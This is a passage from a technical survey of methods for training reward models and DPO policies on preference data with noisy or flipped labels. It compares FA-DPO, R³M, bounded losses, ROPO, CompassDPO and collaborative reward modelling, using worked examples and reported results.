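A single flip rate describes human error crudely. *RE-PO* lists inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise and careless or hostile annotators among the causes of noisy labels, and these affect some pairs more than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* therefore gives each pair its own ε in the flip-probability likelihood. The method is called FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), but the same loss can also train a reward model.

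A logistic regression predicts ε from six features of the pair: the average and absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities under the policy, and implicit rewards. Swapping the answers leaves every feature unchanged, so the predicted ε does not depend on which answer is labelled as preferred, and the label affects the loss only through p.

Training warms up with ordinary DPO. Then, for each batch, it updates the flip model several times with the policy fixed, and the policy several times with the flip model fixed. When the policy ranks a pair against its label, the flip model's update raises the predicted ε for that pair and others with similar features. The pair's weight is zero when ε is one half. Above one half the weight is negative, so training treats the label as reversed. For example, the weight is −0.3 at ε = 0.8 and a margin of 0.

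The warm-up matters because reversing all the policy's preferences and replacing each ε with 1 − ε leaves every loss unchanged, so the likelihood alone cannot distinguish a good solution from the reversed one. In tests on HH_Golden, a preference dataset with very clear differences between answers, accuracy at a flip rate of 20% was 97–99% with the warm-up and 77–85% without it.

The theory has a related gap at the start of training, when the flip probabilities and the policy's predictions are both wrong. One theorem shows that the loss has the same minimiser as cross-entropy on clean labels if the flip probabilities are exactly right. Another shows that the flip model converges quickly if the policy already predicts the true preference probabilities. If the policy is systematically wrong about long answers, for example, the flip model can count the policy's errors as labelling errors.

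The experiments used policies and simulated flips. A randomly initialised logistic model assigned each pair a flip probability based on its features, and the experimenters flipped the pairs with probabilities above 0.8. They let FA-DPO use only the length features so that its flip model would not perfectly match the one that produced the flips.

| Accuracy on clean test pairs | DPO | Label smoothing | Unbiased correction | FA-DPO |
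|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback, no flips | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback, 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden, 40% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback, 40% | 65.0% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 78.9% |

FA-DPO's advantage at high flip rates is very large, but the test suits it unusually well, because the flips followed a fixed rule that had the same logistic form as its flip model and used some of the same features. Human errors may be much less predictable. On UltraFeedback without added flips, FA-DPO was more accurate than DPO, but its answers beat the starting model's no more often (66.9% of the time, against 67.0% for DPO). The comparison also lacks a version with one fixed ε for all pairs, which would show how much of the gain comes from estimating ε for each pair and how much from the likelihood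 itself.

### A shift for each pair

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, model errors as shifts in the margin instead of flips. Each pair has its own shift δ, and the probability of its label is σ(Δ + δ). A large positive δ can make any contrary label probable, so R³M, their method, adds a penalty of λ|δ| to the pair's loss, with λ between 0 and 1. This ℓ1 penalty leaves most shifts at exactly zero. *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters (Long Version)* (2013) had used the same technique for classification. In that paper's simulations, logistic regression with shifts beat the standard version when labels were wrong and did no worse when they were right, because it then set almost all the shifts to zero.

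R³M alternates between the shifts and the reward model. With the scores fixed, the best shift has a simple formula:

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − Δ, 0).

The algorithm computes the shift δ for each sampled pair, then takes a gradient step on the reward model with δ fixed. If the margin Δ is above log(1/λ − 1), δ is zero and the pair keeps its cross-entropy weight, σ(−Δ). If the margin is lower, δ raises Δ + δ to that threshold, where the weight is λ. The weight is therefore the smaller of σ(−Δ) and λ. R³M lowers the cap on the weight from cross-entropy's 1 to λ, but the weight stays at λ as the margin falls further below the threshold, and the loss is still unbounded.

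The amount of protection depends on λ. With λ = 0.75, an isolated pair takes 8.3 units of time to climb from −6 to 0, hardly more than the 7 it takes under cross-entropy. In the one-parameter example, θ settles at 0.51 with λ = 0.75 and at 2.9 with λ = 0.1, so a low cap protects far more.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned rewards can be as accurate as those learned from clean labels. They assume a finite table of prompts and answers, shifts no larger than a fixed constant, and a number of corrupted pairs that grows more slowly than the dataset. A constant flip rate of 20% violates the last condition. The theorem also does not distinguish R³M from ordinary cross-entropy. It uses λ = 1/n in an objective that averages the pairs' losses but sums the penalties, which is equivalent to λ = 1 in the algorithm. At that value, no shift can lower the loss by more than its penalty, so every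 shift is zero and the method reduces to cross-entropy.

Their robotics experiments trained small reward models on synthetic preferences for three simulated robots. One kind of noise flipped the labels on the clearest pairs in each batch, so it directly tests the effect of confidently wrong pairs. The scores below are the policy's return as a fraction of the return from reinforcement learning with the true reward, averaged over ten random seeds.

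| Robot | Cross-entropy, 6% flipped | R³M, 6% flipped | Cross-entropy, 25% flipped | R³M, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

R³M did better in five of the six comparisons, but at 25% both methods lost most of the return. R³M's advantage was larger when the noise mostly affected close comparisons. On Hopper, for example, R³M scored 0.65 and cross-entropy 0.36 at the highest level of that noise. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, since the team chose settings by the policy's return and could choose from nine values of λ for R³M.

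They also applied the method to DPO policies trained from Llama-2 7B on the original labels of two datasets. With Claude 3 Sonnet as judge, R³M beat the starting model 64.1% of the time on dialogue, and DPO beat it 59.9% of the time. On summarisation, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. The dialogue result is hard to attribute to the shifts, because only 1.2% of the dialogue pairs received one and, with λ at 0.75 or above, those pairs lost at most a quarter of their weight. Each win rate comes from 800 prompts, so its standard error is about 1.7 points.

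Claude agreed with the labels less often on shifted pairs than on the rest, so the shifts single out doubtful labels. But their frequency does not measure the error rate. Other methods give error rates of 25% or more for HH-RLHF, the source of the dialogue data. A pair receives a shift only if its margin falls below log(1/λ − 1), which is −1.1 at λ = 0.75 and −1.7 at λ = 0.85, and many mislabelled pairs have margins above that.

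## Mislabelled pairs and hard but correct pairs

A bounded loss produces almost no gradient for a pair at a margin of −6. This is desirable if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, the model is confidently mistaken and training on the pair does little to correct it.

A reward model may confidently rank a pair against its label for at least four reasons. An annotator may make a mistake, such as clicking the wrong answer. Annotators may share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. One annotator may have unusual tastes. Or the label may be correct but contradict a shortcut, a feature the model relies on because it usually accompanies quality.

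A developer would want training to ignore annotators' slips, to learn from labels that contradict a shortcut, and to count unusual tastes in proportion to how many people share them. Shared biases are harder to handle because the model can learn them. If most annotators favour long answers, the model soon favours them too. The pairs it confidently ranks the wrong way are then the ones in which a careful annotator preferred a short answer, and a bounded loss limits how much those pairs can correct the bias.

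The proportion of mislabelled pairs to hard but correct ones also depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose a reward model puts one answer 6 points ahead in each of 10,000 pairs, and annotators mislabel 1 pair in 100. If the model has misjudged ten of these pairs, about 110 labels contradict it, and only 9% of those labels are correct. If it has misjudged 500, about 590 labels contradict it, and 84% of them are correct. Ignoring the contradicting labels is sensible in the first case but harmful in the second, even though the margin is −6 in both.

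### A model that has learned to reward length

Suppose a reward model scores an answer as a × length + b × correctness and trains on 100 correctly labelled pairs. In the 90 easy pairs, the chosen answer is one unit longer and one unit more correct than the rejected one, so the margin is a + b. In the 10 hard pairs, the chosen answer is one unit more correct but one unit shorter, so the margin is b − a.

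Suppose the model starts with a = 6 and b = 0, so it scores answers only by length. The easy pairs have a margin of +6 and the hard pairs a margin of −6. Under cross-entropy, the 90 easy pairs have a combined gradient weight of 0.22, and the ten hard pairs have a combined weight of 9.98. All the pairs push b up, but the easy pairs push a up while the hard pairs push it down. The total push is −9.8 on length and +10.2 on correctness, so the model quickly unlearns the length shortcut.

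Under the tanh-based loss, every pair has the same weight, 0.0025, because the weight is equal at −6 and +6. The 90 easy pairs therefore outweigh the ten hard ones and determine the direction of the net update on length.

| Starting point | Loss | Push on length | Push on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 6, b = 0 | Cross-entropy | −9.8 | +10.2 |
| a = 6, b = 0 | Tanh-based | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| a = 0, b = 0 | Cross-entropy | +40 | +50 |
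| a = 0, b = 0 | Tanh-based | +20 | +25 |

With the tanh-based loss, the model keeps rewarding length, slightly more than before. Its reward for correctness grows a little faster, so the hard pairs' margins rise, but about 400 times as slowly as under cross-entropy. The shortcut would disappear after the long escape time worked out earlier for isolated pairs, but a training run of ordinary length would probably end first.

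In the last two rows of the table, both coefficients start at zero. Correctness then gets a larger update than length under either loss, and the model ranks all 100 pairs correctly from the first step. The tanh-based loss therefore fails only if the model has learned the length shortcut before it learns correctness.

That can happen within a single training run if the shortcut is easier to learn. Suppose the differences in length are five units instead of one. Starting from zero, both losses raise the length coefficient first, and the hard pairs' margins turn negative. Under cross-entropy, those margins fall to about −1.7, then climb back above zero as the hard pairs gain weight and the easy ones lose it. By that time, under the tanh-based loss at the same learning rate, the hard pairs' margins are below −4.5 and still falling.

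### Why the margin cannot separate the two cases

The same numbers can describe bad labels. Let the first feature be correctness and the second a confident tone. In 90 pairs, the annotators chose an answer that was both more correct and more confident. In the other ten, they were misled by a confident answer that was less correct. A reward model with coefficients of 6 and 0 scores answers only by correctness, so it ranks all 100 pairs correctly and contradicts the ten bad labels.

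Every push is the same as before. Cross-entropy now lowers the coefficient for correctness by 9.8 and raises the one for tone by 10.2, which damages a good model. The tanh-based loss leaves the model almost unchanged.

The gradient weight w(Δ) has only one value at Δ = −6, so the hard pairs in the first story and the mislabelled pairs in the second get the same weight. Changing the bounded loss or the cut-off does not change this. In this example, even a method that used all the features and labels could not distinguish the two stories, because their datasets are numerically identical. Distinguishing them requires outside information, such as a second annotator's label, a check of the answer against a known solution, or knowledge of what annotators tend to get wrong.

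A loss that depends only on the margin can at best reflect how often labels at that margin are right. A loss that suppresses pairs the model confidently ranks the wrong way assumes that most of them are mislabelled, and the share that are mislabelled can be estimated from data.

### What pairs with negative margins contain

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made an early estimate in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each on the same pairs in a different order, and called a pair's average margin across the ten models its preference strength. About 25% of the pairs had a negative preference strength, even though the models had trained on them.

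Some of these labels look plainly wrong. One prompt asked how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer was "That's a tough one", while the rejected answer was a paragraph of sensible advice. The average margin was −5.86.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation set and sorted its pairs by preference strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label only 16.4% of the time in the lowest group, where the models most confidently ranked pairs the wrong way. Agreement was 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 95.6% in the highest. If GPT-4 was right, about five in six pairs in the lowest group were mislabelled, which favours a bounded loss on this dataset. But a bounded loss would also give little weight to the group's other 80 or so pairs, whose correct labels are the most useful for training the models.

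GPT-4 is an imperfect judge here because it may rely on the same shortcuts as the reward models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* notes, for example, that AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for its GPT-4 judge's preference for longer answers. If the reward models and GPT-4 both favour longer answers, they will both disagree with a correct label that prefers the shorter one.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also divided the training pairs into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set. Those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate, and models trained on the rest clearly did better. The highest tenth was not the best to train on alone. The later conference paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), reports that training loss on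 this tenth fell quickly while validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting.

Correct labels can also produce results below chance, so such results do not prove that the lowest tenths are mislabelled. In the version of the length example with differences of five units, a model trained only on the ten hard pairs would learn mainly to prefer short answers. It would rank all 90 easy pairs wrongly, although every label it had trained on was correct.

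The evidence from flipping labels has the same problem. In the conference paper, flipping or smoothing the labels of the bottom 20% of pairs reduced the harm from those pairs and improved performance. But if a model trains on one group of pairs alone, reversing every label in the group roughly reverses the scores it learns. A group that gives accuracy below 50% will therefore give accuracy above 50% after flipping, whether or not the original labels were right. In the length example, flipping the ten hard pairs would teach the model that longer is better, and it would rank the 90 easy pairs correctly for a bad reason.

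Wang, Zheng and colleagues then built preference strength into the training target. In one of their methods, the target probability for each label is σ(μ), where μ is the pair's average margin across the ten models. For the pair about studying for a test, the target is 0.003, so training pushes the new model strongly towards the answer that the annotator rejected. This corrects accidental mislabels, but ten models trained on the same pairs in different orders can all learn the same shortcut. If all ten scored answers by length, as in the first example, each hard pair would get a target of 0.002, and the new model would learn the shortcut from those targets.

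### Do difficult pairs help or harm?

A correct label may be of little use to a model that cannot yet recognise what makes the better answer better. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in policies trained with DPO. They first showed that a pair's difficulty is fairly stable. For each of 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step after which a policy's margin stayed above 0.4. The pairs crossed that threshold in much the same order across 40 runs with four language models and different training subsets.

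Tracking every step takes a lot of compute, so they ranked pairs by validation loss instead. They split the training data into random halves, trained a policy on each half, and measured its cross-entropy loss on the other half. After three splits, every pair had losses from three policies that had never trained on it. Validation loss therefore has an advantage over preference strength as Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured it, because their models could memorise a bad label, which would hide the error.

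Gao and colleagues trained four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, and in every case training on only the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs gave better results than training on the full set. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 points on average. They used the reward model ArmoRM to compare the trained models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

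They then tested whether wrong labels caused the decline, using one model, Mistral-7B, and the smaller, cleaner dataset. Flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs did not stop the decline. Neither did changing the learning rate or mixing randomly chosen pairs into each batch. They concluded that label noise was not the main problem.

The flipping test makes it unlikely that most of the difficult labels were wrong, but it doesn't rule out harm from a smaller share of wrong labels. If 30% of the difficult pairs were mislabelled, flipping the labels on all of them would leave 70% mislabelled, so the policy should get worse even if the original errors had done real damage.

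Better evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on increasing shares of the data, starting with the easiest pairs. The best share was about 64% for the smallest model, 71% for the middle one and 81% for the largest. If the pairs between 64% and 81% had been mostly mislabelled, the largest model should not have gained from them, because a wrong label is wrong for every model. These shares are approximate because they are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model.

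A few examples are consistent with this. Around the 60% mark, the labels looked correct but the tasks required particular skills, such as adding two long numbers or translating from Japanese to Filipino. Among the three pairs with the highest loss, two looked mislabelled. In one, the prompt asked for punctuation in a short phrase. The rejected answer supplied it, while the chosen one added several sentences about the scenery of the Pacific coast. These cases illustrate the pattern, but three examples at each level are too few to measure it.

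Dropping the difficult half also had a cost. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, after training on UltraFeedback.

| Starting model | DPO on all pairs | DPO on the easiest half |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.4% | 43.7% |

Gao and colleagues give two reasons for Mistral's steep fall in accuracy. Mathematical pairs are often difficult, so the policy trained on few of them. The policy also often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the automatic marking rejected. Mistral's accuracy recovered to 28.6% when it trained on the easiest 60% of the pairs instead of the easiest 50%, so most of the drop came from leaving out a narrow band of pairs near the limit of what the model could learn.

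These results do not carry over directly to a tanh-based loss. The difficulty ranking is relative, so a pair in the difficult half may have a margin near zero, where the tanh-based loss gives it almost full weight. Gao and colleagues also fixed the selection in advance, while a bounded loss changes each pair's weight as its margin changes. They validated the idea only for DPO, which trains a policy. A reward model only has to recognise good answers, not produce them, so a pair that is too difficult for a policy may still be useful to a reward model.

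### Errors among near-ties

Another objection to bounded losses is that they may suppress the wrong errors. Annotators seldom confuse an excellent answer with a terrible one, but they often struggle to rank two nearly equal answers. If most labelling mistakes involve near-ties, most mislabelled pairs have small margins, and the tanh-based loss gives those pairs the most weight.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* argues for the claim about slips but does not measure an error rate. Its data offer some indirect support. Three to five annotators compared each pair and rated one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other. The averaged ratings favoured the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 points. Slight preferences account for 3.7 of those points, while stronger preferences were split almost evenly, with 23.1% for the second answer and 21.7% for the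 first. A tendency to favour the answer read last fits this pattern better than the possibility that stronger models wrote more of the second answers. Such a tendency matters most when little else separates the two answers, whereas a difference in model strength should have shown up in the stronger preferences as well.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times, and sorted the pairs by the size of the score gap under a reward model trained on the full dataset. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% of the pairs and agreed with the dataset's label less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest gaps, its 12 verdicts were the same on more than half of the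 pairs, and it agreed with the label 83% of the time.

However, Lin and colleagues sorted by the absolute gap, which ignores whether the model agrees with the label. The top fifth therefore includes pairs that the model confidently ranks as labelled and pairs that it confidently ranks the other way. The 17% disagreement in that fifth may well come largely from pairs ranked against their labels, which would be consistent with the low agreement that Wang, Zheng and colleagues found at the most negative margins. Both findings can hold because near-ties can contain most of the wrong labels while the few pairs with very negative margins have the highest proportion of them.

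Suppose 160 labels are wrong, 150 of them at a margin of −0.5 and ten at −4. Under cross-entropy, the total gradient weight is 93 for the 150 pairs and 10 for the ten. The tanh-based loss cuts the total for the ten to 0.2, but each of the 150 still gets 94% of the weight that this loss gives a tie. If all pairs affect the parameters equally for a given weight, suppressing the ten removes only about a tenth of the wrong labels' influence. The benefit is larger if the two answers' internal representations differ much more in the ten pairs than in the other 150, as in the earlier example of one mislabelled pair outweighing 100 correct ones.

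The tanh-based loss has a modest advantage even among near-ties. It gives a pair with a margin of −0.5 the same weight as a pair with a margin of +0.5, while cross-entropy gives them weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Suppose that, of 100 similar near-ties, 70 are correctly labelled and have margins of +0.5, and 30 are mislabelled and have margins of −0.5. The correctly labelled pairs then receive 70% of the total weight under the tanh-based loss and 59% under cross-entropy. Errors on near-ties also do less harm in use, because the two answers are almost equally good.

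A developer who has ratings of preference strength can reduce the weight of doubtful pairs without using the margin. *HelpSteer2-Preference* multiplies the cross-entropy loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly the annotators preferred the chosen answer. At the same margin, a slight preference gets a third of the weight of a strong one, while a hard pair with a strong preference keeps its full weight. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, this raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. The experiment included no artificial label errors, so the gain may come from the extra information in the ratings rather than from robustness to wrong labels. A strong rating for the wrong answer would do three times as much damage as a slight one at the same margin.

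### Underfitting in image classification

The harm from neglecting hard examples first became clear in image classification, where models trained with the tanh-based loss (mean absolute error) learned CIFAR-100 very poorly even from clean labels. Zhang and Sabuncu attributed this to the lack of cross-entropy's emphasis on hard examples, which they considered desirable with clean data and harmful with noisy labels. They argued that without that emphasis, the randomness of training on small batches makes learning difficult. Training was also slower and accuracy lower on the easier CIFAR-10, and they concluded that the loss was unsuitable for demanding datasets such as ImageNet.

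Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry had already noticed the slow training in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They attributed it to the gradient, which can saturate quickly, and left better optimisation methods to future work.

*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent explanation, based on the shape of the loss. It points out that mean absolute error and generalized cross-entropy are non-convex in the network's scores when softmax, the many-class version of the sigmoid, turns those scores into probabilities. The paper links this to underfitting on complex datasets. The length example shows how the two explanations fit together. At a = 6 and b = 0, the tanh-based loss is far above its minimum, with ten of the 100 pairs near its ceiling, yet the surface there is almost flat. A convex loss can't be that flat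 so far above its minimum unless the minimum lies at very distant values of a and b.

Bondugula and colleagues propose replacing softmax with a function matched to each loss, which makes the training problem convex in the scores. They report faster convergence and better calibrated probabilities on benchmark classification datasets, especially with noisy labels. For a preference pair, their version of mean absolute error has a gradient weight of 0 at margins above 1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 below −1. At a margin of −6, a hard but correct pair therefore regains the full weight, but so does a mislabelled pair. Every convex loss that falls as the margin rises keeps its weight on both kinds of pair, because its slope never becomes gentler as the margin drops.

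Reward models avoid the worst of the underfitting if their margins start near zero, but this is not always the case. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. After that training, a pair can have a margin near −4 before preference training begins. The tanh-based loss would give that pair 7% of the weight of a tie, so any shortcut learned from the ratings would be hard to correct.

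## Mixed losses, capped losses and filtering

Adding cross-entropy and the tanh-based loss together gives a compromise between them. Very wrong pairs lose much of their influence but keep some, so training can still correct the model when the label is right. Liang and colleagues used this idea in ROPO, their method for training policies. Its loss is

4α/(1 + α)² · [log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + ασ(−Δ)],

where α, which is at least 1, sets how much the tanh-based part counts. Adding the gradient weights of the two parts gives the ROPO weight described alongside Hölder-DPO. On very wrong pairs only the cross-entropy part still contributes, which is why the weight levels off at 4α/(1 + α)². The main experiments used α = 14, which gives a floor of 0.25.

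| Loss | Weight at +6 | At 0 | At −3 | At −6 | Time from −6 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.0025 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 7 |
| ROPO's loss, α = 14 | 0.009 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 15 |
| Tanh-based | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.0025 | 415 |

The mixed loss does well on two of the earlier examples. With 100 correct pairs and one mislabelled pair that has a feature difference of 50, θ settles at 3.3, and the model gives the correct pairs a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.52 under cross-entropy. For the model that had learned to reward length, the push on length is −1.7 and the push on correctness is +3.4, so training removes the shortcut. But if the ten contrary labels are wrong, as in the confident-tone version of this example, the same pushes damage a good model.

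The cross-entropy part also keeps the best score gap finite, though too large. If 75% of annotators prefer one answer, the best gap is 3.4 instead of 1.1. Liang and colleagues wanted softer probabilities partly to keep the policy from ignoring minority opinions.

### Dropping the pairs with the highest losses

ROPO also removes pairs from training. Each pair gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to a fixed share of the dataset. ROPO minimises the weighted loss over both the weights and the policy. For any given policy, the best choice is a weight of 1 for the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 for the rest. ROPO therefore alternates between training the policy and dropping the pairs with the highest losses. In the main experiments, it drops 20% of the dataset. A dropped pair can in principle return if updates from other pairs lower its loss.

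Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, with some labels artificially flipped. Among the 20% of pairs with the highest losses after training, about 60% had flipped labels with ROPO and 34% with DPO. Both losses fall steadily as the margin rises, so they would pick the same pairs if applied to the same policy. The difference must come from training, probably because the ROPO policy had learned fewer of the flipped labels.

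The theory in the paper makes the difference between DPO and the tanh-based loss look larger than it is. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped and 60% of annotators prefer the better answer in each pair. To guarantee that a flipped pair has a higher loss than a correct one, the policy's predictions must be within 4 percentage points of the optimum for DPO, but only within 50 points for the tanh-based loss. The optimal probability for the better answer is 54% under DPO and 100% under the tanh-based loss, so both conditions amount to giving the better answer a probability above 50%.

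A filter makes many mistakes even if 60% of the pairs it drops are flipped, because the other 40% have their original labels. If the flip rate in the full dataset is 40%, dropping a fifth of the data with this filter lowers the flip rate among the remaining pairs only to 35%.

ROPO tries to return the prompts of dropped pairs to training. For each dropped pair, the policy generates three new answers to the prompt. ROPO pairs each of the two original answers with each new one, marks the original as better, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss out of these six. If the dropped pair was hard but correctly labelled, its prompt returns to training, but the comparison between the two original answers does not. The replacement is also the candidate whose marked order the policy already favours most strongly, so training on it is unlikely to have the same effect as training on the dropped pair.

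The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer. GPT-4 compared it with an answer from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, for UltraFeedback and with the dataset's preferred summary for TL;DR.

| Policy and training data | DPO, no flips | ROPO, no flips | DPO, 40% | ROPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.7 | 87.7 |
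| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0 | 79.0 | 49.6 | 75.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 68.9 | 54.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8 | 78.8 | 35.2 | 79.2 |

The loss seems to matter more than the filter. For Mistral on UltraFeedback with 40% of the preference labels flipped, the mixed loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding the new pairs then lowered it to 87.7%. Liang and colleagues nevertheless call filtering the most effective component. With 805 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the effects of these two later changes are uncertain.

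The gains on TL;DR are probably too large for the loss alone to explain. When Nishimori and colleagues tested ROPO's loss without the other steps, on different data, it beat DPO by only two to three points. The replacement pairs may have helped on TL;DR, because they train the policy to prefer the dataset's summaries to its own, and GPT-4 then compared the policy's output with summaries from the same source.

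### Reversing some labels and capping other losses

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the most strongly contradicted pairs as probably mislabelled and the other high-loss pairs as possibly just hard. Its two-step method trains policies.

The first step partly reverses labels. A pair's loss becomes (1 − w)ℓ(Δ) + wℓ(−Δ), where ℓ is cross-entropy and w is between 0 and 1. This is label smoothing with a separate rate for each pair, so with w fixed the gradient weight is σ(−Δ) − w. To set w, the method calculates how much each pair's loss would fall if its label were reversed. For cross-entropy, that amount is −Δ, so the pairs with the most negative margins rank highest. The sparsemax function then divides a limited budget among the pairs. Only pairs within one point of the batch's lowest margin can receive any of it, and the batch's average w cannot exceed 0.3.

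If a pair at −6 gets w = 1, its gradient weight is −0.0025. The policy already ranks the pair as the reversed label does, so training on it changes almost nothing. A hard but correctly labelled pair that gets w = 1 is therefore about as likely to stay in the wrong order as it would be under the tanh-based loss.

The second step is a form of winsorizing, a statistical technique that replaces extreme values with less extreme ones. In each batch, the method takes the 30% of pairs with the highest losses and moves their losses towards the lowest value in that group's range, the threshold τ:

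(1 − λ)ℓ + λτ.

A larger λ strengthens the cap and shrinks the gradient. The method increases λ for pairs further above the threshold and for batches with more negative margins.

Liu and colleagues say this preserves the gradients of hard pairs, but the formula for λ preserves them only in milder cases. Suppose a fifth of the pairs in a batch have negative margins and all margins are the same size. The average pair in the high-loss group then has λ of about 0.64 and keeps roughly a third of its gradient. Any pair whose loss exceeds the threshold by more than about 1.6 times the group's average excess has λ = 1, so its loss equals τ and it contributes no gradient.

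Both steps use only the policy's margins in the current batch and the stage of training, so the distinction between mislabelled and hard pairs is one of degree. As a check, Liu and colleagues used a separate reward model to score the 1,469 pairs that had received some reversal in one run. It ranked 1,328 of them (90%) in the opposite order to their labels. This supports the selection, but the reward model could share some of the policy's errors.

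They trained four language models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset whose labels record which of two answers is safer. The table shows the percentage of 798 test prompts that each policy answered unsafely, according to one of two automatic judges. It includes Dr. DPO, the worst-case method from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024).

| Starting model and labels | DPO | Dr. DPO | CompassDPO |
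|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, no flips | 57.1 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 30% flips | 69.1 | 32.0 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no flips | 11.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, no flips | 26.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no flips | 20.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

On four other safety benchmarks, CompassDPO had the lowest average rate of unsafe answers for all four models. For Pythia the average was 7.7%, compared with 11.4% for Dr. DPO and 41.2% for DPO. For Qwen the figures were 0.6%, 1.1% and 14.4%.

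CompassDPO's advantage over Dr. DPO is clear for Pythia, especially with flipped labels, but small for the larger models. Its advantage over ordinary DPO is much bigger, but may have little to do with how it treats pairs the model confidently ranks the wrong way. On Llama-3-8B, the unbiased correction, which pushes harder on those pairs than DPO does, also cut unsafe answers from 26.6% to 6.6%. All the methods used the same learning rate and trained for one pass over the data, so ordinary DPO may have learned too slowly.

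Liu and colleagues built a version of CompassDPO that removed the high-loss group's contributions. On Llama-3.2-3B, it gave slightly fewer unsafe answers than CompassDPO, but it did worse on tests of knowledge and conversation and refused more harmless requests. At least some of the high-loss pairs therefore seem to have been useful.

### A second reward model as reviewer

A model that filters its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes, because it never trains on the pairs that would correct them. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by training two reward models together.

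They first tracked how a single reward model learned pairs from HH-RLHF over several passes. For each pair they recorded the average loss, how much the loss varied between passes, and how often the model ranked the pair as labelled (its accuracy). They called pairs with low, stable losses robust, and most pairs were in this group. Non-robust pairs had high losses and low accuracy. Ambiguous pairs had widely varying losses and near-random rankings, and many were hard for people to judge too.

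Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on subsets half the size of the dataset and used each model to optimise a policy. The policy based on robust pairs beat the one based on the full dataset, while non-robust and ambiguous pairs gave poor results. From then on, they treat both groups as noisy. The experiment shows that pairs in these groups were less useful for training, but not that their labels were wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe non-robust pairs as "potentially difficult or noisy".

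In collaborative reward modelling, two models score every pair in a batch. Each model selects the pairs with the highest margins, and the other model trains on that selection with ordinary cross-entropy. The share of pairs they keep is one minus an estimate of the noise level. Before each pass, the method sorts the pairs from large margins to small ones, so that both models learn easy pairs first and progress at a similar pace.

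A second model thus adds information beyond a model's own margin. If one model misjudges a hard pair but the other ranks it correctly, the first still trains on that pair. If one model has memorised a wrong label and the other has not, the second can keep that pair out of the first's training. Accuracy was lower when each model reviewed its own data, which suggests that the exchange helps.

It does not help when both models make the same mistake. If both score answers only by length, the ten hard pairs in the earlier example have the lowest margins under both. With a selection share of 90%, neither model trains on them. Training on the other 90 pairs keeps raising the reward for length, without the large gradients that cross-entropy would give the hard pairs.

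The experiments used reward models with 3 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy after training with 40% of the labels flipped, both on test pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench. It includes a version of ROPO's loss adapted to reward models.

| Training data and test | Cross-entropy | ROPO's loss | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, same dataset | 60.0% | 52.8% | 61.1% |
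| HH-RLHF, RewardBench | 64.4% | 51.3% | 74.4% |
| UltraFeedback, same dataset | 62.6% | 65.3% | 64.1% |
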